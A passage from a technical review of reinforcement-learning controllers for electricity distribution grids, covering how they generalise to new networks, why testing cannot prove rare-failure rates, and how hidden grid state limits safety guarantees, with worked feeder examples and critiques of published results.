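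The grid also changes after training, as operators switch lines, households install solar panels, and utilities build new feeders. *MxGPS* (2026) compared models that predict grid voltages on four networks absent from their training. Those with the lowest error on familiar networks deteriorated the most, which suggests that they had partly memorised the layouts. One model predicted voltages outside the limits at up to 37% of buses on a 300-bus network. The paper's own model, which learned two tasks together, had no such buses on any of the four networks. *LUMINA* (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and safety. When moved from a 30-bus grid to larger ones, the model with the lowest error had substantially larger constraint violations. Including the constraints in the training objective reduced violations about tenfold.

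These are predictors. For controllers, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, trained policies to operate batteries on networks of 34 and 69 buses and then changed the networks in steps:

| Test | Cost savings, as a share of an optimiser with perfect foresight | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| Training network, 34 buses | 70–76% | 4–5 on average |
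| Training network, 69 buses | 53–59% | 33–151 on average |
| Same networks, one or two connections moved | Mostly close to the original | Varied by policy |
| Trained on 69 buses, used on 34 | About 50%, one policy negative | More than after rewiring |
| Trained on 34 buses, used on 69 | About 30% | More than after rewiring |

The violations on the training networks matter as much as the later decline because those networks had not changed. The policies received demand data from every bus but voltage data only from the batteries, so missing information may explain some of the violations. Moving the connections did little harm overall, though one policy's savings on the 34-bus network fell from 73% to about 55% in two of the cases.

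Other controllers have transferred better. In *HetGPS* (2026), a controller for charging electric vehicles was moved to a larger feeder of the same family without retraining. Its violation rate there was 0.57%, compared with 0.51% for a controller trained on that feeder, with an adaptive safety mechanism active for both. On a medium-sized feeder, the transferred controller did slightly better than the local one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) also reports near-complete survival on an unfamiliar grid, with a separate shield in place. Moving to a similar grid seems manageable, but the results from Gao and colleagues show that performance can fall quickly on a different one.

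*Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) tested a controller on 100 outage scenarios absent from its training, and repeated this with three separate samples. Giving the controller more information about the network's shape raised its average reward. But an average does not show how badly the worst of those outages went, which operators also need to know.

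### How long would a test take?

If training cannot guarantee safety, a long test might. Suppose a controller fails with the same probability p in every hour, independently of the other hours. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this probability has to be at most 0.05. Otherwise a controller that fails at rate p would pass too often. Solving for n gives

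n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

For p = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the 3/p rule requires 3 million hours of testing, or about 342 years, without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or about 540 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same 3/p rule, and 4.6/p for 99% confidence.

This problem is older than learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the expected test time was more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Their argument applies to any software tested as a black box.

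Many energy controllers can be tested in less time than the required hours suggest. Running 10,000 identical batteries at once gives 3 million hours of operation in 12.5 days. But the batteries share the same weather, so their hours are not independent, and a fortnight in June includes no winter evenings. Simulation can also save time. A battery controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 12 million decisions in 3 million hours, so a computer that simulates each decision in a tenth of a second can finish the test in about two weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that a slow system can pass such a test if testers can run it much faster than real time.

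A simulated test, however, measures how the controller performs in the simulator. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, point out that controllers trained entirely in simulation may not work on the real system because the two differ. The same difference affects simulated tests. For the result to apply to the real system, storms, faults and unusual demand would have to occur in the simulator as often, and in the same combinations, as in reality. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the test must be identical to the one in future use, "not merely similar". They also require that testers detect every failure.

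One example is software with a maintenance mode that switches on when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Test records don't contain that combination, because nobody uses the mode in normal operation. If the combination comes up occasionally in a new application, the software fails there despite its perfect record.

Learned grid models can have similar hidden weaknesses. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair varied how the same grid was represented in a model's input, for example by renumbering the buses or measuring voltage angles from a different reference bus. These changes don't affect the physics, so they shouldn't affect the answer. They tried 13 such changes on 17 models. Every model gave different answers for at least six, and for at least four the difference was 0.001 or more in the model's units. Fifteen of the models had random weights and served to test the design, but the two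 trained models failed too. In one of those, they traced part of the problem to an indexing bug in the data preparation software, which a test that always stores the grid in the same order would never find.

Retraining the controller also resets the count of logged hours, since the earlier hours were run on the old version. Searching deliberately for failures is more efficient than waiting for them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues for such adversarial tests because random sampling tends to miss rare failures, but acknowledges that they provide no guarantee. A search may find no failures because it looked in the wrong places.

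Aviation does not rely on million-year tests. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this can be rational. Analysis of the software gives some initial confidence that it contains no faults. Perhaps a thousand test flights are then enough to justify the first six months of service with a small fleet, and the experience from those months justifies the next six. A utility could introduce a learned controller in the same gradual way, but it would need the initial confidence from analysis, which is hard to obtain for a neural network.

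### Conventional controllers fail too

Droop control, a common conventional method for inverters, shows what such an analysis looks like. Each inverter responds only to its own voltage. When the voltage is above target, the inverter absorbs reactive power in proportion to the difference, and this lowers the voltage. Suppose one inverter absorbs k megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each p.u. of deviation, and each megavar changes the voltage by x p.u. If the voltage is a distance e from the level at which it would settle, then one step later

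e(t+1) = −kx · e(t)

If kx is below 1, the deviation shrinks. With x = 0.05 and k = 10, it halves at each step. With k = 25, a deviation of 0.01 p.u. becomes −0.0125, then +0.0156, and the oscillation grows until the inverter reaches its capacity.

With many inverters, x becomes a matrix. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) derives a stability condition for that case and suggests that droop control will become unstable more easily on large networks. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) warns against giving every inverter the same slope, because inverters at the end of long rural lines are more sensitive. In *Network-Cognizant Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Grids* (2017), overly aggressive settings made the voltage oscillate above 1.05 p.u.

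These analyses rest on approximate models. *Certifying Frequency Stability for Systems with Line Dynamics and Heterogeneous Bus Dynamics* (2026) checked droop control of frequency at settings within the range that engineers commonly suggest for batteries. The settings failed the stability criteria, and a detailed simulation then became unstable. The simplified model correctly identified the settings as risky, but it indicated an oscillation at about 2.7 Hz, while the simulated grid oscillated at about 1.7 Hz.

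Droop control is easier to analyse than a neural network policy because its behaviour depends on a few numbers with a physical meaning. If a utility replaces a cable, an engineer can recalculate kx before switching the feeder back on. The neural network policy that Gao and colleagues used has on the order of 100,000 weights. Neural network verification can sometimes bound its outputs, but no one can derive a stability condition by inspecting its weights.

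A rule that is easy to analyse can still work badly. Spain's renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power, an even simpler rule than droop control, and this contributed to the 2025 blackout.

### Can learning reduce violations?

A controller without a safety guarantee may still cause fewer violations than the alternative. The largest improvements appear in comparisons with doing nothing. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid by changing how lines connect. Without intervention, the grid survived an average of 10.5% of the 8,064 time steps. With their best controller, which searches possible future actions before choosing, it survived 98.43%. This figure averages the peak results from four runs, and survival time had a standard deviation of 515 steps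 across scenarios. Learning alone did not always help, since with one standard algorithm the grid survived only 1.1% of the steps, far fewer than without intervention. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also reports 70 to 90% fewer voltage violations than without intervention.

Doing nothing is a weak baseline, however. Zetto and colleagues note that rule-based systems, some combined with exhaustive search, have repeatedly finished in the top three of competitions that use such grids.

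*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) found no advantage for a learned controller over droop control. Under mild loading, both cut the hours with low average voltage from 13 to 6. When the vehicles' own needs restricted the batteries, there were 12 such hours with the learned controller and 11 with droop control. Under heavy loading, there were 17 hours of low voltage with either controller or with none.

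## Why does missing information make the guarantee harder?

If a controller breaks a limit when part of the grid's state is hidden from it, there may be no better controller that could have avoided the violation, whereas there usually is one when the whole state is known.

Take a new feeder with a near bus and a far bus, each supplying one street. P₁ and P₂ are the megawatts that the near and far streets feed into the cable, with negative values for consumption. The substation holds the head of the feeder at v₀ = 1.00 p.u. In a linear approximation, the voltage at the near bus is v₀ + r₁(P₁ + P₂), and the voltage at the far bus is

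v = v₀ + r₁(P₁ + P₂) + r₂P₂

where r₂ is 0.1 p.u. per megawatt. The head and the near bus have meters, but the far bus has none. One afternoon, one street generates exactly what the other consumes, so P₁ + P₂ = 0. Either street could be the one generating:

| | Far street exporting | Far street importing |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ (MW) | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| P₂ (MW) | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Metered power at the head (MW) | 0 | 0 |
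| Metered voltage at the near bus (p.u.) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unmetered voltage at the far bus (p.u.) | 1.06 | 0.94 |

The voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., and the controller can raise or lower it only for the whole feeder, at the substation transformer. The controller has to lower the voltage by at least 0.01 p.u. if the far street is exporting power, and raise it by at least 0.01 p.u. if the street is importing. No single action keeps the voltage within the limits in both cases.

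### When the possible states share no safe action

The same argument holds whatever the details of the feeder. Let B be the set of states that are possible given everything the controller has observed, and let A(x) be the set of actions that are safe in state x. To guarantee safety, the controller needs an action that is in A(x) for every x in B. If no such action exists, every policy fails in at least one of the possible states, whether the policy is a neural network, a droop rule or a person, because it chooses its action using only the observations, which are the same in all of those states.

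Choosing an action at random doesn't help either. Every action fails in at least one state of B, so the failure probabilities in the different states add up to at least 1. With two possible states, the policy fails at least half the time in one of them.

*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) gives an example with six states and two actions, "blue" and "red". With full information, a controller that starts in any of states 1 to 4 can stay safe by choosing blue in state 3 and red in state 4. But states 3 and 4 can produce the same observation, so any controller that relies on observations fails when it starts in one of them.

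Ambiguity alone does not make the controller unsafe. If the far street were exporting or importing only 0.4 MW, the far voltage would be 1.04 or 0.96 p.u., and the controller could safely do nothing. On this feeder, some action is safe in every possible case as long as the possible far voltages span no more than 0.10 p.u., the gap between the limits. That corresponds to up to 0.5 MW in either direction.

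The result also depends on which actions are available. Disconnecting the far street would end the voltage violation in both cases, but its residents would lose power.

### What memory and measurements can resolve

A controller can sometimes use an earlier observation to work out which state the system is in. In Yang and Ozay's example, if the system starts in state 1 or 2, the controller can keep it safe by remembering the first observation, even though the system inevitably visits the ambiguous states later.

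Suppose a crew briefly disconnected the feeder's near street at 14:50, and the head meter then showed 0.6 MW flowing back to the substation. At 15:00, a controller that has stored this reading can lower the voltage by 0.03 p.u., which keeps the far bus within its limits for any P₂ between −0.2 and 0.8 MW. The old reading is therefore good enough unless the far street's output has risen by more than 0.2 MW or fallen by more than 0.8 MW since 14:50.

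A voltmeter at the far bus would also resolve the ambiguity, provided its reading arrived before the controller had to act. It would only need to distinguish 1.06 from 0.94 p.u., so any error below 0.06 p.u. would be acceptable. Testing a small change in the transformer's setting would not help in this model, because the metered voltages would shift equally in both cases.

### Beliefs and belief supports

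The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) defines it with a finite set of states, a distribution over initial states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The definition also includes a set of observations and a rule linking each state to what the controller observes there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version, in which O(z | s) is the probability of observing z in state s.

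The controller's belief b assigns each state a probability, given all observations and actions so far. After action a and observation z, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

where N is the sum of the numerators over all s′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The sum over s predicts where the system may have moved, and O(z | s′) then favours the states that fit the observation.

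Suppose the far street is known to be exporting at 15:00. In each quarter-hour it has a 10% chance of switching permanently to importing, and the near street always changes so that the meter readings stay the same. The belief therefore changes only through the prediction. The probability that the far street is still exporting is 0.9 at 15:15 and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at 16:00.

A guarantee that the system will never enter an unsafe state depends only on the belief support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. The controller's actions must therefore be safe even in a state with a probability of one in a million. Junges and colleagues state that if a policy can give this guarantee from one belief, some policy can give it from every belief with the same support. At 15:15 the support already contains both states, so the controller can no longer give the guarantee, even though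 lowering the voltage would be right nine times out of ten.

This affects how useful a sensor is. Suppose a sensor at the far bus reports whether the street is importing and is right 95% of the time. If it reports "importing" at 15:15, the probability of importing rises from 0.1 to

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

This is useful evidence, but both states remain possible. A reading from the poor voltmeter, whose error never reaches 0.06 p.u., would rule one of them out. For a strict guarantee, a wide error bound that always holds is more useful than a small typical error. State estimation usually assumes normally distributed noise, which has no bound, so a measurement with such noise never rules out any state with certainty.

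Updating the support requires a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues show that the list may include transitions that never occur but must not omit any that do. If the list does not allow for households in the near street installing panels, the true state may be missing from the support.

Planning software for large models often approximates a belief with a random sample of states. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) warn in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* that this sample may miss unsafe states. For example, a random sample of 1,000 misses a state with a probability of one in a thousand about 37% of the time.

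### Computing a safe policy

A guarantee depends only on the support, the set of states the system could be in, so a planner can treat each support like a fully visible state. It starts with all supports that contain only safe states. It then deletes any support where every action either breaks a limit or could lead to a deleted support, and repeats this until nothing changes. For each support that remains, there is a policy that keeps the system safe forever.

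The feeder has three supports: {exporting}, {importing} and {exporting, importing}. The planner first deletes {exporting, importing} because it has no common safe action. It then deletes {exporting} because, although lowering the voltage is safe now, both states will be possible 15 minutes later. Only {importing} remains, because in this model the street never switches back. The missing meter rules out a permanent guarantee even at 15:00, when the controller knows the state exactly.

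A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, since each state is either in or out of a support and a support cannot be empty. Three states give 7 supports, and twenty give 1,048,575. The number of states doubles with each house that can either export or import, so ten houses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ supports.

Metering reduces the number of possible supports, because all states in a support must fit the latest observation. If meter readings divide twenty states into ten pairs, each pair has three supports, for a total of 30. Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas instead of listing the supports. They report handling models with billions of supports, though the fast version of their method may miss some situations in which safety is achievable.

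Complexity theory shows which of these difficulties better software could remove:

| Question | Everything visible | Some of the state hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy earns the most over a limited number of steps? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Which policy earns the most discounted reward over unlimited time? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Can some policy stay safe forever with probability 1? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
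| Can some policy stay safe forever with at least a given probability, such as 0.999? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

The PSPACE result comes from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published in 1987. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but probably not in polynomial time. The paper also shows that an optimal policy most likely cannot be run efficiently online, even after unlimited computation in advance. Training a neural network is computation in advance, so this result still applies.

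*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) brings together the results on safety. Deciding whether a policy can stay safe forever with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, which means it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. This follows from earlier work on games with hidden information. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether a policy can stay safe forever with any probability above zero is also EXPTIME-complete. They note that even approximating the highest achievable probability is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it correctly for every model, however long it runs.

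Perfect safety is easier to decide than 99.9% safety. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, explains that a planner can check a worst-case requirement one course of events at a time, but must weigh all possible courses of events together to evaluate an expected cost. Limits over a time window can also be checked one course at a time. For example, if a line may exceed its continuous rating for at most 15 minutes in any hour, a planner can record the last hour in the state and treat the rule as an ordinary limit.

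Rintanen also considers models that list variables, such as one per house, instead of individual states. He shows that deciding whether a policy can maintain safety in these models takes exponential time with full information and doubly exponential time, of order 2 to the power 2ⁿ, with partial information. The ten-house example has the same doubly exponential growth.

Guaranteeing permanent safety with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is no easier than guaranteeing it with probability exactly 1. *Revelations* (2024) proves that if policies can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired, some policy achieves exactly 1. Otherwise, under any policy, some path reaches an unsafe state within 2ⁿ − 1 steps, where n is the number of states, so the probability of failure has a positive lower bound. But this bound can be extremely small. With ten states and transitions that each have a probability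 of at least 0.1, the bound is only 10⁻¹⁰²³. A planner could therefore reject a controller because of a risk too small to matter in practice.

A safe policy may also need a lot of memory. Chatterjee and colleagues build models from several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. The controller can't see which loop it is in or its position in that loop. Each loop has an action that is forbidden at its last position, and one extra action is safe only at that position. With loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, the extra action becomes necessary after 210 steps, when the controller would be at the last position of whichever loop it is in, and it is unsafe at any earlier step. The controller therefore has to count to 210 in a model with 19 states. Adding loops of 11 and 13 states raises the count to 30,030 but the number of states to only 43.

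These are worst-case results for finite models, and real feeders are not made of prime-numbered loops. A planner has to round continuous voltages to a finite set of values, and it can avoid undecidability by planning for a fixed period, such as the next 96 quarter-hours. The results still rule out a general method that is fast and exact for every grid. A developer has to exploit the structure of a particular network, accept an overly cautious answer, or give up the strict guarantee.

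### What learning adds

The impossibility argument applies to any controller, but learning adds further problems. A trained policy can exploit correlations between quantities it observes and quantities it doesn't. Suppose that in the training data, the far street is exporting in 99% of the cases where the head meter reads zero on a sunny afternoon. A policy that always lowers the voltage at that reading then breaks a limit in only 1% of those cases and earns a high reward.

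Later, households in the near street install solar panels, and those in the far street buy electric cars. The head meter still reads zero on sunny afternoons, but the far street is now importing power. The policy lowers the far voltage from 0.94 to 0.91 p.u., which makes the violation worse. Testing on held-out data from the original period would not have revealed the problem, because those data contain the same correlation.

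Outdated load profiles cause similar errors in state estimation, but an engineer can replace a load profile more easily than a correlation inside a neural network. Further learning on the live feeder would not correct the policy either, because the penalty for violations depends on the far voltage, which nobody measures.

A simulator does contain the far voltage, and developers often use such hidden information in training. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a method common in robotics and autonomous driving. Developers first train an expert policy, often called the teacher, with access to the simulator's full state. They then train a second policy, the student, to imitate the teacher from ordinary observations. The teacher is easier to train, but the student still lacks the teacher's extra information when it is deployed.

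*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that when the teacher relies on information hidden from the student, the student can learn only the statistical average of the teacher's actions. Suppose the teacher keeps the feeder within its limits by lowering the voltage by 0.03 p.u. when the far street is exporting and raising it by 0.03 p.u. when the street is importing. If both cases are equally common, a student trained to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's action learns to leave the voltage unchanged, which breaks a limit in both cases.

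A student that copies the teacher's mix of actions also does badly. If the far street is exporting in 80% of cases, this student lowers the voltage 80% of the time and raises it 20% of the time, regardless of the true state. It breaks a limit in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. Always lowering the voltage would break a limit in only 20% of cases, so imitating a perfect teacher can be worse than following a crude rule.

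The teacher also never has to look for information. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) gives an example with three doors in which the teacher knows the right one and walks straight through it. The student doesn't know which is right, so it learns to choose at random. A grid controller might be able to request a reading from a smart meter in the far street before acting, but a teacher that already knows the voltage would never demonstrate this. To address this, the paper proposes collecting training data from the student's own behaviour.

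*RAIL* (2026) instead restricts the teacher during training to information that the student can also recover from its observations, so the student can apply the teacher's policy directly. This removes only the training error caused by the gap between teacher and student. On the two-street feeder, a restricted teacher could not tell the two cases apart and, like the student, would have no safe action.

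### A good estimator and a safe controller can fail together

Engineers commonly design a controller as if the full state were available and then feed it an estimate instead. This can fail even when the estimator and the controller each work as designed. On the two-street feeder, suppose both cases are equally likely. The estimate of the far voltage with the smallest mean squared error is then the average of 1.06 and 0.94, or 1.00 p.u. A controller that corrects the voltage whenever it is outside the limits would be safe if it received the true value. Given the estimate of 1.00 p.u., it does nothing, and the voltage stays outside the limits.

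The estimate in that example is off by 0.06 p.u., but the combination can also fail when the estimates are accurate and merely late. Let e be the deviation of a voltage from its target of 1.00 p.u., and suppose the controller subtracts 1.2 times the deviation at each step. With current information,

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 e(t) = −0.2 e(t)

A deviation of 0.02 p.u. shrinks to 0.004 after one step and 0.0008 after two. Now suppose the estimator reports the exact deviation, but one step late:

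e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 e(t−1)

If the voltage has been steady at 0.02 p.u. above target, the estimate is exact when the controller starts. But after eight steps the deviation is −0.051 p.u., below the lower limit, and the swings keep growing. The estimator is accurate while the voltage is steady, but the controller's actions change the voltage. Testing the estimator on past data, without the controller acting on its output, would not reveal the instability.

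This failure has a classic precedent. When a system is linear, its costs are quadratic and its noise is normally distributed, engineers can design the best controller and the best estimator separately, and the combination is optimal for the model. With full information, such a controller is also guaranteed to remain stable under a phase error of 60 degrees or a change in gain of 6 dB, about a factor of two. Doyle's 1978 note *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed by counterexample that no margin is guaranteed once the controller relies on an estimator.

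According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), such a controller might work very well when the real system responds exactly as modelled, yet become unstable if the response is 10% weaker or stronger. In a distribution network, the outer cable's resistance affects how much a battery at the far end changes the voltage there, and a 20% error in that resistance can go undetected. Some combined designs are less fragile, but a design can be optimal for the model and still become unstable when the model is slightly wrong.

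Agrawal and Panagou (2022) make the same point about safety limits in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*. They warn that an estimator and a controller designed independently may not keep a system safe, even without disturbances. In one of their solutions, the estimator produces a set guaranteed to contain the true state, and the controller may choose only an action that is safe for every state in that set. This is the common-safe-action condition again. They acknowledge that such a controller can be hard to design, though they tested their methods in simulation and on a small drone.

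The controller must therefore account for how uncertain the estimate is. *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023) notes that acting on a single estimate instead of the full set of possible states is suboptimal in general. The set also has to account for future estimates and their errors, because the controller's next actions will depend on them. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting the path that the estimate would follow under a backup controller and surrounding it with an envelope wide enough to contain the true state. If the whole envelope stays safe and ends in a region where the backup controller can hold the system, a safe action always exists, even when the equipment has limited power.

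The proof assumes that the measurement noise has a known bound, that the model of the system is exact, and that the measurements determine the state. In one simulated example, the controller receives measurements of a moving mass's position but not its speed. Successive positions determine the speed, so the error bound shrinks and the controller can be less cautious over time. On the two-street feeder, however, no number of readings from the head and the near bus can determine the state of the far street while the two streets balance.

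## How do learned controllers perform when they see only part of the grid?

On the two-street feeder, the meter readings contained no information about which street was exporting. Readings from real feeders usually contain more, because neighbouring houses get the same sunshine and their residents cook dinner at similar times. A few readings may then be enough for a controller to infer the rest and avoid most violations, though without any guarantee. Several research groups have measured how many violations remain, all in simulation.

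### Meters at one bus in ten

One of the more detailed tests comes from RWTH Aachen University, the energy company E.ON and the network operator Schleswig-Holstein Netz. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year in quarter-hour steps on the layout of a real low-voltage network. The loads are synthetic and represent a future with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. A random 10% of the buses have meters, and the controller can curtail devices (reduce their generation or consumption) at those same buses.

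The control chain has two learned components. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, infers from the readings whether there is a violation anywhere on the network. If it finds none, the controller does nothing. Otherwise, a neural network called the actor sets how much to curtail at each controllable bus, then adjusts those amounts over several steps as it receives new readings.

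Training involves another network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward for each combination of readings and action. The actor then changes its weights to raise the predicted reward. As long as a violation remains, the reward is

r = −ν(√(V/0.2) + √S)

where V is how far the worst bus is outside its voltage limits in p.u., S is the relative overload on the worst line, and ν is a positive constant. Once no violation remains, the reward is positive and falls with the amount curtailed. With the settings that Hoppe and colleagues chose, curtailing everything still earns about 0.12, so no saving can outweigh a violation. The battery's $20 penalty in the earlier example did not have this property.

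V and S cover every bus and line, including the 90% of buses without meters. During training, the simulator supplies these hidden values for the reward and for the random forest's training labels. After training, both components use only data from the metered buses. In the test, the researchers also used the simulator's full state to count violations at unmetered buses.

| Test condition | Reduction in total size of violations | Cases still in violation | Violations the detector missed |
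|---|---|---|---|
| No control | | 726 | |
| Accurate readings and network model | 98.9% | 60 | 0.3% |
| Half the expected meter noise | 98.9% | 65 | 0.7% |
| 5% random error in line parameters | 79.6% | 301 | 9.2% |

The controller reduced the total size of violations by 98.9%, but 8% of the violating cases were still in violation. These remaining violations were small, averaging about 13% of the original size. The test set is a fifth of the data, so its 60 quarter-hours of remaining violation correspond to about 75 hours a year, compared with about 900 without control. To do this, the controller curtailed a little less than twice as much power as an optimiser with full information.

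Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With the line errors, the mean violation was 0.00046 p.u., against 0.0030 without control. That is a reduction of about 85%, but the published figure is 79.6%. The detector missed 119 violations in that test. If those were 9.2% of the total, there were about 1,290 violating cases, but the published count is 726. The line errors did far more harm than noise by any of these figures, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

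The test was also somewhat easier than a real year. Hoppe and colleagues removed all operating points with a voltage outside 0.8 to 1.2 p.u., because protection equipment would normally deal with those. They also don't mention keeping neighbouring quarter-hours together when they split the data. If 18:00 and 18:30 were in the training set, a test case at 18:15 would differ little from the training data.

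An earlier controller from the same project seemed to do better with fewer meters. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Curative Curtailment with Partial Measurement Availability*, Wolf, Böttcher and colleagues (2024) made 7% of the buses observable and used one neural network without a separate detector. It resolved all but 22 of 7,041 violating cases. In those 22, it detected an overload but curtailed too little. However, the training cases were altered copies of the test cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller would perform in new situations.

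Hoppe and colleagues retrained a slightly modified version of this design, which reduced violations by 90.9%. They say both designs were trained for the same number of steps, but list 200,000 for the older design and 500,000 for the new one, so the comparison may favour the detector.

### Why wrong line data did more harm than noise

To simulate noise, Hoppe and colleagues added a random error to each reading, with a standard deviation of half the manufacturer's stated uncertainty range. Even at this full level, violations still fell by 98.8%. The detector missed 15 violations instead of 4, and its false alarms rose from 7 to 49.

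For the line errors, they multiplied the resistance, reactance and capacitance of every line by random factors with a standard deviation of 5%. They trained the detector and the actor on this altered network and tested them on the original one, which stood in for the physical grid.

Suppose a heavy evening load lowers the voltage at an unmetered bus by 0.052 p.u., to 0.948, below a limit of 0.95. In a simulator whose model resistance is 5% too low, the drop is only 0.049 p.u. and the voltage is 0.951. The simulator labels this case as harmless in the training data, so the detector will miss the violation every evening that the same load occurs. Meter noise, by contrast, changes from one reading to the next, so noise that hides a violation at 18:00 may not hide it at 18:15.

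Hoppe and colleagues conclude from the lower curtailment that voltages in the altered network were too high, which apparently led the controller to curtail too little. Different random errors could have led it to curtail too much. They describe only one altered network, so the 79.6% is a single result, not an average over possible errors.

A missed violation also stops the rest of the control chain, because the actor never runs. Most missed violations were close to the limit, but in one group of cases the controller curtailed nothing even though the violations were relatively strong. Missed detections can explain at most 119 of the 301 remaining cases, so in most of the 301 the actor ran but corrected too little. The remaining violations were also larger than before, averaging 37 to 49% of their original size, depending on which of the conflicting figures is right.

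Independent errors in each line are a fairly mild test because they partly cancel out along a cable. If ten sections contribute equally to a voltage drop of 0.06 p.u., independent errors of 5% change the total by about 0.001 p.u. If the utility recorded the wrong cable type for the whole street and all ten sections are off by 5% in the same direction, the total changes by 0.003 p.u. Hoppe and colleagues leave changes in load profiles and errors in the network's layout, such as a wrong switch position, to future work.

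Researchers often recommend RL for voltage control because accurate network models are hard to obtain. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) makes this argument, for example. The Aachen results weaken it. A controller trained in a simulator needs no network model once it is running, but the simulator uses one, and the controller learns that model's errors during training.

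### Learning without the hidden voltages

A utility could avoid the simulator's errors by training on the real network, but then it couldn't count voltage violations at buses without meters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (Liu, Guo and Xu, 2024) studies this situation on simulated networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses. In the hardest setting, the controller receives only the power at the substation and the voltages at fewer than 10% of the buses, and the reward counts violations only at those buses.

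The controller also uses a cautious critic. When the same readings fit several states of the network, this critic predicts the 20th percentile of outcomes rather than the average, as an ordinary critic would, so the actor learns to avoid actions that would go badly in a fair share of those states. This slightly increased power losses and considerably reduced violations, though it is still far from guaranteeing that none occur.

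Violations at the metered buses fell almost to zero. Across all buses they were slightly higher, but still well below the level without control, because the voltages of neighbouring buses rise and fall together. The paper charts these results but does not give the number of violations.

Liu, Guo and Xu consider the penalty for violations about right when only 5 to 10% of the later training episodes, each 1,000 steps long, have none. If more episodes are free of violations, the penalty may be too high. Such training would be risky on a live feeder because the controller has to cross the limit many times to find the cheapest setting next to it.

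The information can be even more limited, with each household's battery controller using only its own smart meter. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025), each controller represents the rest of the network as one voltage source behind one impedance. It calculates that impedance from two successive readings of its own voltage V and current I:

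Z = (Vₜ − Vₜ₊₁) / (Iₜ₊₁ − Iₜ)

The formula assumes that nothing else on the network changes between readings, which may be 15 minutes apart. If the household's own current barely changes while a neighbour plugs in a car, the formula divides the neighbour's effect on the voltage by a number close to zero, and the impedance comes out far too large. At one point, the resulting voltage estimate was about 100 p.u. Correction formulas fitted to past data reduced the typical error to within 4%, and a neural network to within 2%. But 2% is still 0.02 p.u., or 40% of the distance between nominal voltage and the limit.

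The test network has 18 buses and three batteries of up to 60 kW each. When only one battery was active, it reduced violations compared with no control, although one bus sometimes stayed below 0.95 p.u. because its battery was already at full power. When all three were active, they charged at the same time, which pushed the voltage below 0.95 p.u. Each controller had learned to make strong corrections because it had trained as if it were alone.

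To address this, neighbouring controllers share their planned actions and estimated voltages, and an optimiser adjusts the plans. A scaling factor also shrinks every action. With three batteries, voltages stayed within limits when the factor was above about 0.5, but with six it had to be below about 0.4. A utility would therefore have to retune the controllers as households buy batteries. These results also appear only in charts, without a violation rate.

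### Two benchmarks

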